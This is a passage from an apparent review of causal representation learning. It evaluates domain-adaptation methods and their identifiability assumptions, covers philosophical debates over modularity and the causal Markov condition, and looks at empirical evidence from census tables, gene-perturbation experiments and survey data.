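The baseline figures came from earlier papers, so differences in training may explain part of the lead on PACS. Kong and colleagues' network scored 82.1% there with the classification loss alone, compared with 76.6% for the published baseline trained only on the source domains. On Office-Home, it scored slightly below the corresponding baseline.

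The evidence for minimal change is weaker still. Kong and colleagues varied the number of changing variables, n_s, on PACS:

| Changing variables, out of 64 | Average accuracy | Spread between runs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 92.66% | 0.98 |
| 4 | 93.48% | 0.34 |
| 8 | 92.05% | 2.14 |

They interpret the peak at four as support for minimal change, arguing that two variables are too few to describe the domains and that eight allow unnecessary changes. But the averages differ by less than 1.5 points, and the results with eight variables varied by more than that between runs. A stronger test would have let all 64 variables change.

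PACS has too few domains for the identifiability theorem to apply, even with only two changing variables. The benchmark results are good evidence that iMSDA is a useful classifier, but they don't show that it recovered the true content and style, or that recovering them was why it was accurate.

### When label frequencies differ

Requiring a representation to have the same distribution in every domain causes errors when the label frequencies differ. Suppose horses make up 50% of the pictures in one domain and 80% in another. If the representation has the same distribution in both domains, any classifier that uses it must predict "horse" equally often in each. Its error rates in the two domains then add up to at least 30%.

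Liu and colleagues resampled the PACS dataset to make the label frequencies differ between domains. They then compared ordinary training on the source data with four methods that learn invariant representations. Three of the four methods did better than ordinary training when the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the label distributions was about 0.3, but all four did worse when it was about 0.7.

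Their own method allows the distribution of content to change but assumes that P(Y | content) stays the same, a setting they call latent covariate shift. It averaged 87.4% at a divergence of 0.3, compared with 86.6% for the best alternative. On a harder collection of wildlife pictures, it was the only adaptation method that beat ordinary training. However, much of its performance again came from a reward for confident target predictions, which contributed around ten points on PACS.

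Li, Cai and colleagues estimate the label frequencies in the target and use them to adjust training. Their technique solves the same kind of equation as in the flu example, with a classifier's predictions in place of the fevers, so it works only if the classifier makes each type of error at the same rate in the target as in the sources. If the classifier recognises 90% of horses in photographs but only 60% in sketches, the technique will underestimate how many of the sketches show horses. Allowing both the style and the label frequencies to change is more realistic, but it makes this requirement harder to meet.

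### Separating the causes and effects of a label

Ng, Li and colleagues allow any mechanism to change, including the label's. A natural first step is to recover the label's Markov blanket, which consists of its direct causes (parents), direct effects (children) and the other direct causes of those effects (spouses). Once these are known, no other variable in the system helps to predict the label. In the flu example, if vaccination (V) affects flu, and flu and sunstroke (S) both cause fever (F), then the Markov blanket of flu is V, F and S.

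Having all the predictive information is not enough, because the way it predicts the label may change. Ng, Li and colleagues show that

P(Y = k | V, F, S) is proportional to P(F | Y = k, S) × P(Y = k | V)

Only two mechanisms appear on the right: the one for the label and the one for its effect. A classifier trained on the blanket therefore survives some changes but not others:

| What changes in the target domain | Does the classifier remain correct? |
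|---|---|
| The share of people who are vaccinated | Yes |
| How common sunstroke is | Yes |
| How well the vaccine protects against flu | No |
| How often flu causes a fever | No |

To correct for the last two changes, the learner has to know which role each part of the representation plays. In the example with only flu and fever, the blanket is just fever. If fever were a cause of flu and only the distribution of fever had changed, the probability of flu given a fever would stay at 0.73. If fever is an effect and only the share of people with flu has changed, that probability is 0.80. A learner that recovers the blanket only as a single block can't distinguish these cases.

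Ng, Li and colleagues prove that the blanket can be recovered as a block under conditions similar to those for recovering a Markov network. With an extra assumption about intimate neighbours, the variables that a learner may be unable to separate, they prove that the parents, children and spouses can each be recovered as a separate block. The assumption is that, apart from the label itself, a parent's intimate neighbours are all parents, a child's are all children, and a spouse's are all spouses.

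They call this assumption mild, but it fails in the example above. Flu and sunstroke both cause fever, so all three are linked to one another in the Markov network. If fever has no effects within the model, sunstroke is an intimate neighbour of fever, although sunstroke is a spouse of the label (flu) and fever is its child. The same problem arises whenever an effect of the label has another latent cause and no effects of its own.

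### Changes with few dimensions

Even with the three groups separated, the learner still has no labels in the target domain. What it can observe there is a mixture over the possible labels:

P(F | V, S) = Σₖ P(Y = k | V) × P(F | Y = k, S)

The left-hand side is known, but both factors on the right may have changed. Ng, Li and colleagues use the minimal-change principle to separate them. They assume that P(F | Y, S) changes only through a limited number of parameters, and that there are enough source domains to learn the range of possible changes. The first assumption limits the dimension of the change, not the number of mechanisms that change.

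For example, suppose the clinics record temperatures instead of fever or no fever. In the source clinics, patients without flu have temperatures close to 37 degrees, and patients with flu have temperatures close to a value between 38.5 and 39.5 that depends on the strain. At a new clinic, 40% of temperatures cluster around 37 degrees and 60% around 39. The size of the upper cluster gives the share of patients with flu, and its position gives the effect of the strain. The learner can therefore estimate both changes without any diagnoses from the new clinic, even if both mechanisms have changed.

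This works because the possible temperature distributions for patients with flu are linearly independent of those for patients without it. Suppose that two sets of label probabilities and conditional distributions give the same mixture. The difference between the mixtures is zero, so by linear independence the difference for each label is also zero. Integrating over temperature then shows that the label probabilities are equal, so the conditional distributions are too. Fever recorded as yes or no fails the condition because the target data then contain only one number, the share with a fever, which can't determine both the share with flu and the effect of the strain.

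GAMA, the method based on this theory, averaged 77.3% on Office-Home and 93.7% on PACS, compared with 76.2% and 93.5% for iMSDA. The difference on PACS is smaller than the variation between runs for some of the targets. On Office-Home, removing the parts that estimate how the label and its effects change reduced GAMA's average to 76.0%, which is some evidence that modelling the changes helped.

These results have limitations similar to those of the iMSDA results. Like the earlier theorem for Markov networks, the identifiability theorem needs far more domains than the four in each collection. Ng, Li and colleagues also weighted five parts of the training objective differently depending on the target domain. A user without target labels would have no obvious way to choose these weights.

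### A single picture from outside the training range

The methods so far need many target pictures. Kong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Extrapolation*, study a harder case with one source domain and a single target picture unlike any in the source data. They assume that the label depends only on an invariant variable c, whose value for the new picture also occurs in the source data. Only the changing variable s, such as the camera angle, is outside its source range. They prove separate results for dense shifts, which may affect every pixel, and sparse shifts, which affect only some.

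For dense shifts, c must take finitely many values, such as kinds of animal, and s must not move too far:

distance of s from its source range ≤ D / 2J

D is the smallest distance between pictures of the correct class and pictures of any other class at the edge of the source range, and J is an upper bound on how fast a picture changes as the latent variables change. For example, if D is 10 and J is 2, s can move up to 2.5 units beyond the source range, because the picture then changes by at most 5, half the gap between the classes. After training on front views, a cat seen slightly from the side should still be recognisable, but a cat seen from behind may look like another animal.

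For sparse shifts, s can change by any amount, as long as the unaffected pixels still determine c. For example, someone who has only seen cows on grass can recognise a cow on the moon. Transfer fails if the change removes the part that distinguishes the object, as when a corrupted top stroke makes a 7 look like a 1. The theorem also requires that an object's pixels depend on one another in a way that lets the learner find the unaffected region.

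"Sparse" refers here to pixels, not mechanisms. Brightening the lamp in the ball pictures alters one mechanism but affects every pixel, so it is a sparse mechanism shift but a dense pixel shift. The pixel condition is also strict, requiring either that s affect no more pixels than it has dimensions or that no pixel depend on both c and s. A cow's shadow on the ground could violate the second version, because the shadow's shape depends on the cow and its colour depends on the ground.

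Kong, Chen and colleagues tested the theory on simulated data with two classes, using one target point in each of 50 runs. Their method classified 69% to 78% of the target points correctly, depending on the type and size of the shift. A model trained only on the source data scored 45% to 59%, and iMSDA scored 36% to 54%. The comparison with iMSDA is not very informative, because iMSDA needs a whole distribution of target data rather than a single point. An accuracy of around 72% is clearly better than guessing, but far below what the theorem would give if its conditions held and training were perfect.

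An experiment with real photographs fits the distinction between the two kinds of shift better. Kong, Chen and colleagues added noise to regions of different sizes and applied an existing adaptation method. As the noise became more severe, the error rate rose sharply for large regions but hardly changed for small ones. They also added a reward for confident predictions to a method that adapts to individual pictures by reconstructing them, and accuracy on a set of corrupted photographs rose from 59.1% to 65.1%. They interpret this reward as moving the estimate of c towards values common in the source data, so their theory offers one explanation for why confidence helped iMSDA so much.

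### Conditions for transfer

Block-wise recovery is often enough for transfer, since a classifier can use any invertible version of the relevant variables. If the target domain has no labels, several other conditions must also hold. A few labelled target examples would relax some of them. However, in the work on adaptation speed, how fast a causal model adjusted depended on which mechanism had changed.

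1. **The encoder extracts the same information in the target.** If every source scanner shows bone as white and the new one shows it as black, the encoder may confuse bone with air.
2. **The representation keeps the information needed for the label.** An encoder that ignores hue because it varies between cameras can't tell ripe tomatoes from unripe ones.
3. **The source domains separate the relevant variables from the irrelevant ones.** If every source picture of a cow also shows grass, and no other picture does, the classifier may learn to recognise grass.
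4. **The rule that predicts the label either stays the same or can be worked out from unlabelled data.** Suppose a hospital starts to record flu only after a positive laboratory test. The meaning of the label has changed, but the patients' symptoms have not, so the unlabelled data contain no sign of the change.
5. **Changes in the target resemble those among the sources.** If source clinics differ only in their strain of flu, and patients at the new clinic have taken medicine that lowers their temperature, the learner may conclude that the new strain is milder or that fewer patients have flu.
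6. **Target pictures stay within the range of the source data, or leave it in a way that preserves the differences between classes.** Photographs taken at night may be so dark that cats and dogs look the same.

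## Are real causal systems modular?

Most methods described so far assume that some mechanisms can change while others stay the same. Philosophers have disagreed since the 1990s about whether causal systems in general work this way. Daniel Hausman and James Woodward treat separately changeable mechanisms as part of what causation means, but Nancy Cartwright argues that many ordinary systems lack them.

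### The argument from manipulation

Woodward's criterion for counting mechanisms is that distinct ones should be "changeable (in principle) independently of one another" (quoted in Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2020, *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*). Hausman and Woodward (1999), in *Independence, invariance and the causal Markov condition*, used this idea to defend the causal Markov condition, which says that once we know a variable's direct causes, the variable is independent of everything it does not affect. Causal representation learning also depends on this condition, because it lets us write a joint distribution as the causal factorisation.

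In outline, the argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose that X does not affect Y, and hold the direct causes of X fixed.
2. Any remaining variation in X comes from its own noise term.
3. A change in this noise moves X without disturbing any other mechanism, so it acts like an intervention on X.
4. An intervention on X cannot change Y, because X does not affect Y.
5. X and Y are therefore independent once the direct causes of X are fixed.

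Hausman and Woodward concluded that anyone who gives up the Markov condition must also give up the view that people can use causes to manipulate their effects.

The third step is the weak one. Suppose a molecule at rest splits into two halves, which fly off in opposite directions, and nothing about the molecule beforehand determines which half goes left. (Some interpretations of quantum mechanics allow this.) Given the molecule's state, each half has a 50% chance of going left, but they never both do. The Markov condition therefore fails, since the direction of one half reveals the direction of the other even when we know their common cause. Yet a physicist who later deflects one half does not change the path of the other, as modularity requires.

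The philosopher Daniel Steel argued that Hausman and Woodward's conclusion is substantially weaker than the Markov condition, and that their argument is invalid even for that weaker conclusion. He blamed two features of their definition of modularity. It concerns only pairs of variables, and it concerns interventions that cut a variable off from its causes. To see why pairs are not enough, suppose three coins are random except that they always show an even number of heads. Any two of them are independent, but two together determine the third. The molecule illustrates the other problem, because what happens after an intervention cuts a variable off from its causes may not show how the variable behaves while they still act on it. Steel found that a different definition of modularity makes the argument valid, but he doubted that the repaired version explains much about why the Markov condition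 should hold.

Hausman and Woodward (2004), in *Modularity and the Causal Markov Condition*, acknowledged gaps in the original argument and reconstructed it. In a second paper that year, *Manipulation and the causal Markov condition*, they argued that giving up the condition means accepting spontaneous correlations, which conflicts with what people expect of causes they can manipulate. Cartwright (2006), in *From metaphysics to method*, replied that their premise is not really about manipulation, but says that a relation is causal if it passes a particular kind of test. She added that such tests are available without the Markov condition.

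The two sides agree on more than this exchange suggests. In *Against modularity, the causal Markov condition and any link between the two* (2007), Cartwright accepts Hausman and Woodward's separate claim that an equation expresses a true causal law if it stays invariant under interventions on the causes. But she rejects the claim that every effect in a causal system must be separately manipulable.

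As in the earlier example of smoking and cancer, mechanisms that can change separately may still have dependent noise, so a method that assumes both separate change and independent noise has to justify each assumption.

### The toaster and the bomb

Cartwright (2001), in *Modularity*, distinguishes two meanings of "modularity". The first is that one could replace the laws for a single effect without changing any other laws, which is close to the definition given earlier. The second is that every effect has a cause of its own, which affects the rest of the system only through that effect. Cartwright sees no grounds for assuming that the first always holds, but the paper's arguments are about the second.

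For linear systems without randomness, the claim that every effect has a private cause amounts to writing

xᵢ = (weighted sum of the other causes of xᵢ) + uᵢ

where the u's can vary independently and none of them is always zero. Cartwright calls such systems "epistemically convenient", because an experimenter can change one uᵢ and watch what follows from the change in xᵢ.

The main counterexample is a toaster. When the toast is done, a heat sensor expands and completes a circuit, which releases a lever. The lever's movement breaks the circuit and pushes the toast rack open. The rack is bolted to the lever, so it moves exactly as the lever does, and no further cause can move the rack alone.

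Hausman answers that people usually leave out some of the causes. The rack's movement also depends on the bolts, which have nothing to do with breaking the circuit, so the bolts could be the rack's private cause. Cartwright rejects this for several reasons. The bolts are part of what makes the machine this kind of toaster, so they explain why its causal laws hold instead of being one of the causes those laws describe. The bolts are always tight in toasters built to the design, and although a real factory will produce some with loose bolts, the looseness may not be independent of other faults. Loosening a bolt also wouldn't let an experimenter move the rack through its whole range.

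The second counterexample is a bomb that nobody can defuse. Its parts work only in a vacuum under a sealed cover, so no one can reach one part of the chain without affecting them all. If causation required private causes, either such a bomb would be impossible to build or the events inside it would not be causes and effects, and neither is plausible.

People may believe that private causes are universal because they confuse a condition that makes causal claims easy to test with a condition for their being true, an explanation Cartwright credits to the philosopher Arthur Fine. Suppose that a treatment raises the level of a drug in patients' blood by 2 units and improves their recovery by 10 points, 4 of which come from feeling cared for. Dividing 10 by 2 gives 5 points per unit of the drug, but the drug itself contributes only 3 per unit. The treatment is not a private cause of the drug level,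 because it also affects recovery by another route. We can still work out the drug's effect if we know how much the other route contributes. Cartwright points out that we need this knowledge in any case, since assuming that there is no other route means assuming that its effect is zero.

The general point is right, but Cartwright's example is less convincing. Medical trials give a control group a placebo to measure the effect of being treated, and Cartwright takes this to show that researchers manage without a separate way to manipulate the drug. But replacing the placebo with the real pill changes only the drug level, so the trial does give researchers a separate way to manipulate the drug.

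### Does the objection apply to comparisons between domains?

Learning from several domains requires one mechanism to differ between two datasets while others stay the same. It doesn't require that someone can adjust a cause that affects only that mechanism. Suppose one factory's toasters have loose bolts, so the rack lags behind the lever, but the lever still breaks the circuit as usual. Only the rack's mechanism then differs between this factory and others. Comparing domains means comparing systems, so it doesn't matter if, as Cartwright would say, these toasters are a different causal system. Modularity only has to hold for the domains being compared.

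The objection is stronger against two other assumptions, independent noise and positive density. Many of the latent-variable models described earlier give every variable its own independent noise term, which is a private cause. In a toaster with tight bolts, the rack has no noise of its own, because the lever's position determines the rack's. Theorems that assume a positive density over all the latent variables therefore don't apply, and an encoder needs only one variable to represent both parts as long as the bolts stay tight.

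The objection also affects theorems that require a perfect intervention on every latent variable. For example, setting the rack's position independently of the lever would mean taking the toaster apart. Theorems that only require mechanisms to vary across domains rely on a much weaker assumption.

### Systems that settle or adapt

Many systems respond to a disturbance by moving to a new equilibrium. In *Conditional independences and causal relations implied by sets of equations*, Blom, van Diepen and Mooij (2020) analyse a bathtub with the tap running and the drain open. As the tub fills, the deeper water raises the pressure at the drain, which increases the outflow. The level stops rising when outflow equals inflow.

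To put numbers on this, let the inflow be 6, let the pressure equal the depth, and let the outflow be the drain size times the pressure. With a drain of size 2, the depth settles at 3. The table shows the equilibrium after various changes:

| Change | Outflow | Pressure | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| A larger drain, of size 3 | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Moving the tub to the Moon | 6 | 3 | 18 |
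| Holding the depth at 4 | 8 | 4 | 4 |

A model of the tub's equilibrium reverses the order in which the tub works. Inflow determines outflow, outflow and drain size determine pressure, and pressure determines depth. This model handles the larger drain correctly. It also handles moving the tub to the Moon, where gravity is about a sixth as strong and only the mechanism for depth changes. But because depth has no effects in the model, the model wrongly implies that holding the depth at 4 would leave the pressure at 3. Blom and colleagues show that when data come from a system like this one, a standard algorithm for learning graphs from conditional independences produces output with no straightforward causal interpretation.

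The best reply is that the equations are still modular if we keep track of which variable each one governs. The depth stops changing when inflow equals outflow, so "inflow equals outflow" is the equation for depth, even though depth does not appear in it. To hold the depth at 4, we replace that equation with "depth equals 4" and keep the others, which gives the correct pressure of 4 and outflow of 8. *From Ordinary Differential Equations to Structural Causal Models* (2013) shows that replacing equations this way gives the right equilibrium whenever the system is stable under the intervention. However, we cannot tell from data collected at equilibrium which equation belongs to which variable. To find out, we need to watch the system change or know how it works.

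An intervention can also prevent a system from reaching equilibrium. *Beyond Structural Causal Models* (2018) studies a chemical reaction in which a substance S flows in at rate k₀ and combines with an enzyme E to form a complex C, which turns into the product at rate k₂C. If someone holds C at any value other than k₀/k₂, the difference S − E increases or decreases without bound and the system never settles. In this system, equations derived from conserved quantities also generally hold under fewer interventions than those derived from a variable's rate of change, which hold under every intervention on other variables. For example, the total amount of enzyme, free and bound, stays constant only until someone controls one of the two forms.

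A gas is a simpler case, where the direction of causation depends on what people do to it. Heating a gas from 300 to 330 kelvin in a rigid container raises its pressure by 10%. Under a freely moving piston, the same heating raises the volume by 10% and leaves the pressure unchanged. Denver Dash argued that equilibrium models of such systems can misrepresent their causal relationships, because a model of the gas under the piston gives the wrong prediction if someone clamps the piston. Weinberger replies in *Intervening and Letting Go* that clamping the piston and releasing it are two different physical actions, each with its own correct model. Neither model is better, since a model of the clamped piston cannot predict what happens when someone releases the piston.

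Weinberger's reply convincingly defends equilibrium models, but it makes modularity conditional. The other mechanisms stay the same only under a specified set of interventions, which for one of the models excludes clamping the piston. A representation learned from pictures of bathtubs whose water level has settled could therefore transfer to domains with different taps or drains, and even to other planets, but not to a domain where someone controls the depth directly.

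Systems that regulate themselves are harder still. Weinberger (2023), in *Homeostasis and the Faithless Foundations of Causal Inference*, uses the example of the Watt governor, a device that reduces the steam supply when an engine runs too fast. Over long periods, the engine's speed can appear independent of its load, although the load affects it. This violates faithfulness, an assumption behind several of the methods for finding causal direction. Weinberger expects such cases to be widespread and proposes using different models for different time scales. The bathtub behaves similarly. A larger drain raises the outflow from 6 to 9 at first, but the falling water level then brings it back to 6, so a dataset that records only the final state doesn't show the initial increase.

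Intervening on the regulated variable might not help. Weinberger (2025) points out in *Homeostasis and Causal Control* that homeostatic systems keep a variable within a range instead of holding it constant. Their control mechanisms rely on changes in that variable, so fixing it would disable the mechanism under study.

### Variables linked by definition

Some variables cannot change separately because one partly defines the other. For example, an object cannot change from red to blue without also changing shade. Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025) use this example in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* to introduce a dispute about social categories.

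Hu and Kohler-Hausmann discuss a study of graduate admissions at Berkeley, which accepted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants. The gap disappeared within departments, because women applied more often to the competitive ones. The usual causal model has one arrow from sex to choice of department and another from sex to admission, and treats the two as separate mechanisms. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann object that many of the supposed effects of sex are part of what sex is as a social status. They argue that changing all of these patterns would change what the variable means in our society, so the mechanisms are not separable even in principle.

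Mossé and colleagues reply that modularity has to hold only within a model, and that a category and the features that constitute it belong in different models. For example, a bird might be trained to peck at anything red. One model has arrows from shade to pecking, and a simpler one has arrows from colour to pecking. A rule links the two models by assigning crimson and scarlet to red, and cyan and turquoise to blue. The simpler model is acceptable if every change from a shade of red to a shade of blue has the same effect on pecking. Colour and shade still cannot change separately, but this does not violate modularity because no single model contains both.

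This reply works well for the bird but is harder to apply to social categories. In one experiment, researchers sent employers CVs with randomly assigned names, and those with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names. Suppose names and universities both help to constitute race. Changing "Greg" to "Jamal" and changing "Harvard" to "Howard" (a historically Black university) would then both count as changing race, but they might affect callbacks differently. If they did, changing race would have no single effect in the simpler model. Mossé and colleagues think that whether race groups the underlying features well enough to be useful as a cause is largely an empirical question, although deciding how to combine different effects also requires moral judgement.

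The reply therefore replaces an assumption that is false by definition with one that researchers can test. A learned representation should not include both a variable and a function of that variable. If an encoder returned both shade and colour, for example, the two could not change independently in any set of domains.

### Variables that merge several mechanisms

A variable can also be too coarse. Total cholesterol is a standard example, because it combines a harmful type, LDL, with a type associated with lower risk, HDL. Suppose that a risk score is 2 × LDL − HDL in two populations, and that LDL and HDL are independent and normally distributed with the same averages in both. Only their variances differ:

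| | Population 1 | Population 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of LDL | 9 | 4 |
| Variance of HDL | 1 | 6 |
| Variance of total cholesterol | 10 | 10 |
| Rise in risk per unit of total cholesterol | 1.7 | 0.2 |

The biology that turns cholesterol into risk is the same in both populations, and only the distributions of the two causes of risk have changed. But a researcher who measured only total cholesterol would see the same distribution of the total in both populations and a very different relationship between the total and risk. Counting changed mechanisms would then identify the wrong mechanism as the one that changed. The effect of an intervention on the total is also ambiguous, since raising it by one unit could raise the risk by 2 or lower it by 1.

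The obvious solution is to split the variable, but this isn't always possible or desirable. Mossé and colleagues suggest accepting a coarse variable if nearly all the ways of changing it have effects close to their average. Many everyday variables pass this test, though total cholesterol does not. A finer description also isn't automatically better, as Lange and Kording illustrate with two explanations of a broken vase. One describes cracks spreading through a network of molecules, and the other is that the cat knocked the vase off the shelf. The second is far simpler and more useful to someone deciding where to put the next vase.

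### Modularity as a standard for choosing variables

These cases suggest treating modularity as a standard for choosing variables instead of a fact about the world. If two variables cannot change separately, we should redraw the model. The lever and the rack become one variable, colour and shade go into separate models, and cholesterol splits into its two types. Lange and Kording support a similar view, since they regard a causal model as useful to an agent with particular goals, not as a description of the world. Cartwright also thinks that what counts as a cause depends on the purpose, but concludes from this that no single test, including modularity, will suit every case.

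Modularity cannot be the only standard for choosing a model's variables, because it is too easy to satisfy. Merging every variable into one makes the model trivially modular, since no separate mechanisms remain, but it also leaves no causal structure to learn. Modularity therefore has to be weighed against the need for a model detailed enough to answer the questions people have.

A more serious worry is that the standard makes modularity untestable. Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025), in *What is causal about causal models and representations?*, illustrate this with two variables, A and B, which have means of 0, variances of 1 and 2, and a covariance of 1. If A causes B, setting B to 5 should leave the distribution of A unchanged. If B causes A, it should move the mean of A to 2.5. But either model can be defended against a contrary result. Suppose someone sets B to 5 and finds that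 A now always equals 1. A defender of A → B can answer that the experimenter must have intervened on A as well. If the distribution of A had stayed the same, a defender of B → A could have answered that the experimenter also changed the mechanism for A.

Jørgensen and colleagues prove that the problem is general. If an action counts as an intervention on B only when it changes B's mechanism and no others, then no action can refute a model that fits the observational data. They also prove that no rule for matching actions to interventions can avoid this circularity and also satisfy four properties that seem natural. They describe five rules that avoid it, each of which may violate some of these properties. Pearl's reply to Lucas about the side effects of policies is circular in the same way.

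The problem also arises when data come from several domains. Jørgensen and colleagues show that, under mild conditions, a model with an arrow between every pair of variables can reproduce any collection of distributions if any number of its mechanisms may change. Modularity alone therefore rules out nothing, but it becomes testable once we limit the changes. For example, if we know that an action altered only one mechanism, and B moves to 5 while A stays the same, we can reject B → A because it would require both mechanisms to change. The minimal-change principle makes learning easier, but it also provides the kind of limit that modularity needs to have testable consequences.

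Researchers have to fix this limit and the variables before they see the results, or they could explain away any failure by adding a variable. *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (Beretta, 2026) gives the example of the climate, where the relationship between greenhouse gases and temperature may look different in different periods because solar activity or ocean circulation has changed. Including these factors could restore a stable mechanism, which would be a real discovery if the larger model correctly predicted temperatures in a period not used to build it. If nobody can measure the missing factor, the explanation may still be true, but researchers could use explanations of this kind to dismiss any evidence against modularity.

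## What do real data show about the two assumptions?

Few studies have tested modularity or minimal change directly on real data. Researchers more often test methods that rely on these assumptions, which provides weaker evidence. A method can fail because its training went wrong, even if its assumptions hold, and it can succeed for reasons unrelated to them, as may have happened in the accuracy tests on PACS and Office-Home. The direct evidence comes mainly from census tables, gene experiments and social surveys.

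### Which part of the distribution shifts in tables of data?

In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (2023), Liu, Wang and colleagues trained classifiers on data from one place or year and applied them to data from another. They used three sets of US census records, plus records of traffic accidents and taxi trips. They wanted to know how much of the lost accuracy came from a change in P(X), the distribution of the features, and how much from a change in P(Y | X), the relationship between the features and the outcome.

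To separate the two, they evaluated the classifier on a shared distribution of features, which gives most weight to cases that are common in both places. An invented example shows how this works. Suppose a classifier trained in one region predicts people's incomes from their type of job:

| Type of job | Share in first region | Share in second region | Error rate in first region | Error rate in second region |
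|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 80% | 20% | 10% | 15% |
| Farm | 20% | 80% | 20% | 40% |

The overall error rate rises from 12% to 35%. On the shared distribution, which has equal numbers of office and farm workers, the error rate is 15% with the first region's incomes and 27.5% with the second's. So 12.5 of the 23 points come from the change in P(Y | X), and the other 10.5 from the different mix of jobs.

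Liu and colleagues applied this to 169 pairs of source and target in which accuracy fell by more than eight points. In 87.2% of the pairs, the change in P(Y | X) accounted for more than half of the loss. (The paper's introduction gives a figure of 80% for pairs "primarily" affected in this way.) These are some of their examples:

| Source and target | Accuracy lost, in points | Share due to P(Y \| X) |
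|---|---|---|
| Taxi trips, New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% |
| Income, California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% |
| Public health insurance, Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% |
| Traffic accidents, California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% |
| Public health insurance, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% |
| Income, mostly younger to mostly older Californians | 11.2 | 0% |

Liu and colleagues created the shift in the last row by resampling, because they found few natural cases in which P(X) was mainly responsible. *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023), a later version of the same paper, again reports that changes in P(Y | X) were the most common. It also reports that algorithms designed to withstand distribution shift did no better than ordinary ones.

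These results are evidence against assuming covariate shift in tabular data, but they are much weaker evidence against modularity or sparse mechanism shift. The study measured lost accuracy rather than the number of mechanisms that changed, and P(X) alone may combine dozens of mechanisms. It also looked only at pairs with a large loss. A flexible classifier may lose little accuracy when only P(X) changes, so the sample probably underrepresents such shifts.

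The most important problem is missing features, which Liu and colleagues think are the main reason P(Y | X) changes so often. Suppose income depends on schooling and the local wage level by the same rule everywhere. If the table leaves out the wage level, P(income | schooling) will differ between California and Puerto Rico even though only the mechanism for local wages has changed. Sparse mechanism shift is then true of the full system, but someone who tested it on the table's columns would wrongly conclude that the mechanism for income had changed.

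If this explanation is right, recording the missing feature should make the relationship more stable. Liu and colleagues recommend looking for such features, and their case study of income prediction suggests this can help. They expect the problem to be less common with images, since the pixels usually contain most of the information needed for the label. Their percentages therefore may not apply to the photographs that causal representation learning often uses.

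### One altered gene can change many others

Gene perturbation experiments are closer to a direct test, because the experimenters know which gene they targeted. In a Perturb-seq experiment, they use the gene-editing tool CRISPR to perturb chosen genes and measure the activity of thousands of genes in each cell. Perturbing one gene can change the activity of many others, just as changing the mechanism for altitude changed every downstream variable in the weather example. *Causal Network Discovery from Interventional Count Data with Latent Linear DAGs* (Zhang and Li, 2026) presents a model that shows how far these effects can spread.

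In their model, each gene's true activity is a weighted sum of the activities of its direct causes, plus a constant and noise. The matrix A contains the weights. If an experiment perturbs only gene ℓ, the average activities of all the genes change by

Δμ = γ (I − A)⁻¹ e_ℓ

where γ is the strength of the perturbation and e_ℓ is a vector with a 1 for the targeted gene and zeros elsewhere. The inverse matrix adds up the effects along every causal route, so the change can reach every gene downstream of the target.

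For example, suppose that each unit of gene 1 raises gene 2 by 0.5 and lowers gene 3 by 1, and that gene 4 equals twice gene 2 plus half of gene 3, apart from noise. An experiment then lowers gene 1 by 2 units on average:

| Gene | Change in average activity | Change predicted from its direct causes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 | 0 |
| 2 | −1 | −1 |
| 3 | +2 | +2 |
| 4 | −1 | 2 × (−1) + 0.5 × 2 = −1 |

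All four genes changed, but only gene 1 departed from its usual rule. Widespread change in gene activity therefore doesn't refute sparse mechanism shift. Testing the hypothesis means checking whether each gene still responds to its direct causes as before, which requires knowing what those causes are.

Zhang and Li do not test the minimal-change principle, because their model assumes that each experiment alters the rule for one gene. This assumption lets them recover the network. Each experiment gives one column of (I − A)⁻¹, so if every gene is targeted at least once, they can invert the matrix to obtain A. The assumption is reasonable for a tool aimed at a single gene, but it would fail if the tool also altered a second one. It also covers only the weights and constants. The model allows the noise of any gene to differ between experiments, so strictly speaking, several mechanisms may change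 at once.

Other work on gene perturbation uses "sparse" in a different sense. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Representation Good for Single-Cell Perturbation Prediction?*, argue that the effects of perturbations occupy only a small part of gene expression. They support this partly by noting that a widely used dataset has about 284 distinct perturbations but measures about 19,264 genes. But the number of perturbations the experimenters tried doesn't show how much each one changed, since a single perturbation could affect thousands of genes.

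They also report that simple classifiers identified the perturbation less accurately from the representations of three large gene-expression models than from principal components, a standard linear summary of the data. This fits the idea that perturbations cause only a small part of the variation between cells, which a general-purpose model may fail to capture. But a weak effect can be spread over many mechanisms, so this result is evidence about the size of the changes, not the number of mechanisms that changed.

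Jiang and colleagues then build the division into their own model. One block of latent variables must have the same distribution under every perturbation, and a training penalty pulls the block's value in each perturbed cell towards its value in an unperturbed cell. The model will return an invariant block even if the perturbation changed everything. *Learning Latent Dynamical Causal Processes for Single-Cell Perturbation Prediction* (Jiang, Abbasnejad and colleagues, 2026) makes the same division for cells measured at several times. Its identifiability theorem also assumes an encoder that gives the same invariant output for perturbed and unperturbed cells with the same background state. Real experiments do not provide such pairs, because each measurement comes from a different cell.

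### Do countries differ in only a few mechanisms?

Sparse mechanism shift is less plausible for countries than for gene experiments, because differences between countries aren't restricted to one target. Garg, Stettler and colleagues (2026), in *Discrete Causal Representations from Heterogeneous Domains*, examined this case with the World Values Survey, which asks people about their beliefs and circumstances. They used 85,851 responses to 37 questions, collected between 2017 and 2022, and treated each country as a domain.

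The model has three latent variables, each with three levels. It is Bayesian, so it combines the data with prior beliefs about what is likely. One prior gives each mechanism an expected 10% probability of differing from a shared baseline in any given country. Another rules out changes too small to detect, which prevents the model from fitting chance fluctuations with many tiny changes.

Garg and colleagues interpreted the three latent variables as economic hardship, demographics (mainly age and marital status) and cultural conservatism, based on the questions that each variable affected most. The model found the same variables when every mechanism was free to change in every country, so finding them does not require assuming sparse change. Garg and colleagues also report that hardship and demographics influence conservatism, but say that the causal graph would be arbitrary without the priors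 on change. The survey therefore gives us a reason to believe in the variables, but their causal order is only as credible as the assumption of sparse change.

The more interesting result is that the model found only "mild sparsity" in the changes between countries, although the prior strongly favoured sparsity. This counts against the hypothesis that few mechanisms change, since the data moved the estimate away from the prior. Garg and colleagues reply that many of the changes were small, so the effective sparsity is higher. That may be right, but it weakens the hypothesis to the claim that few mechanisms change by much.

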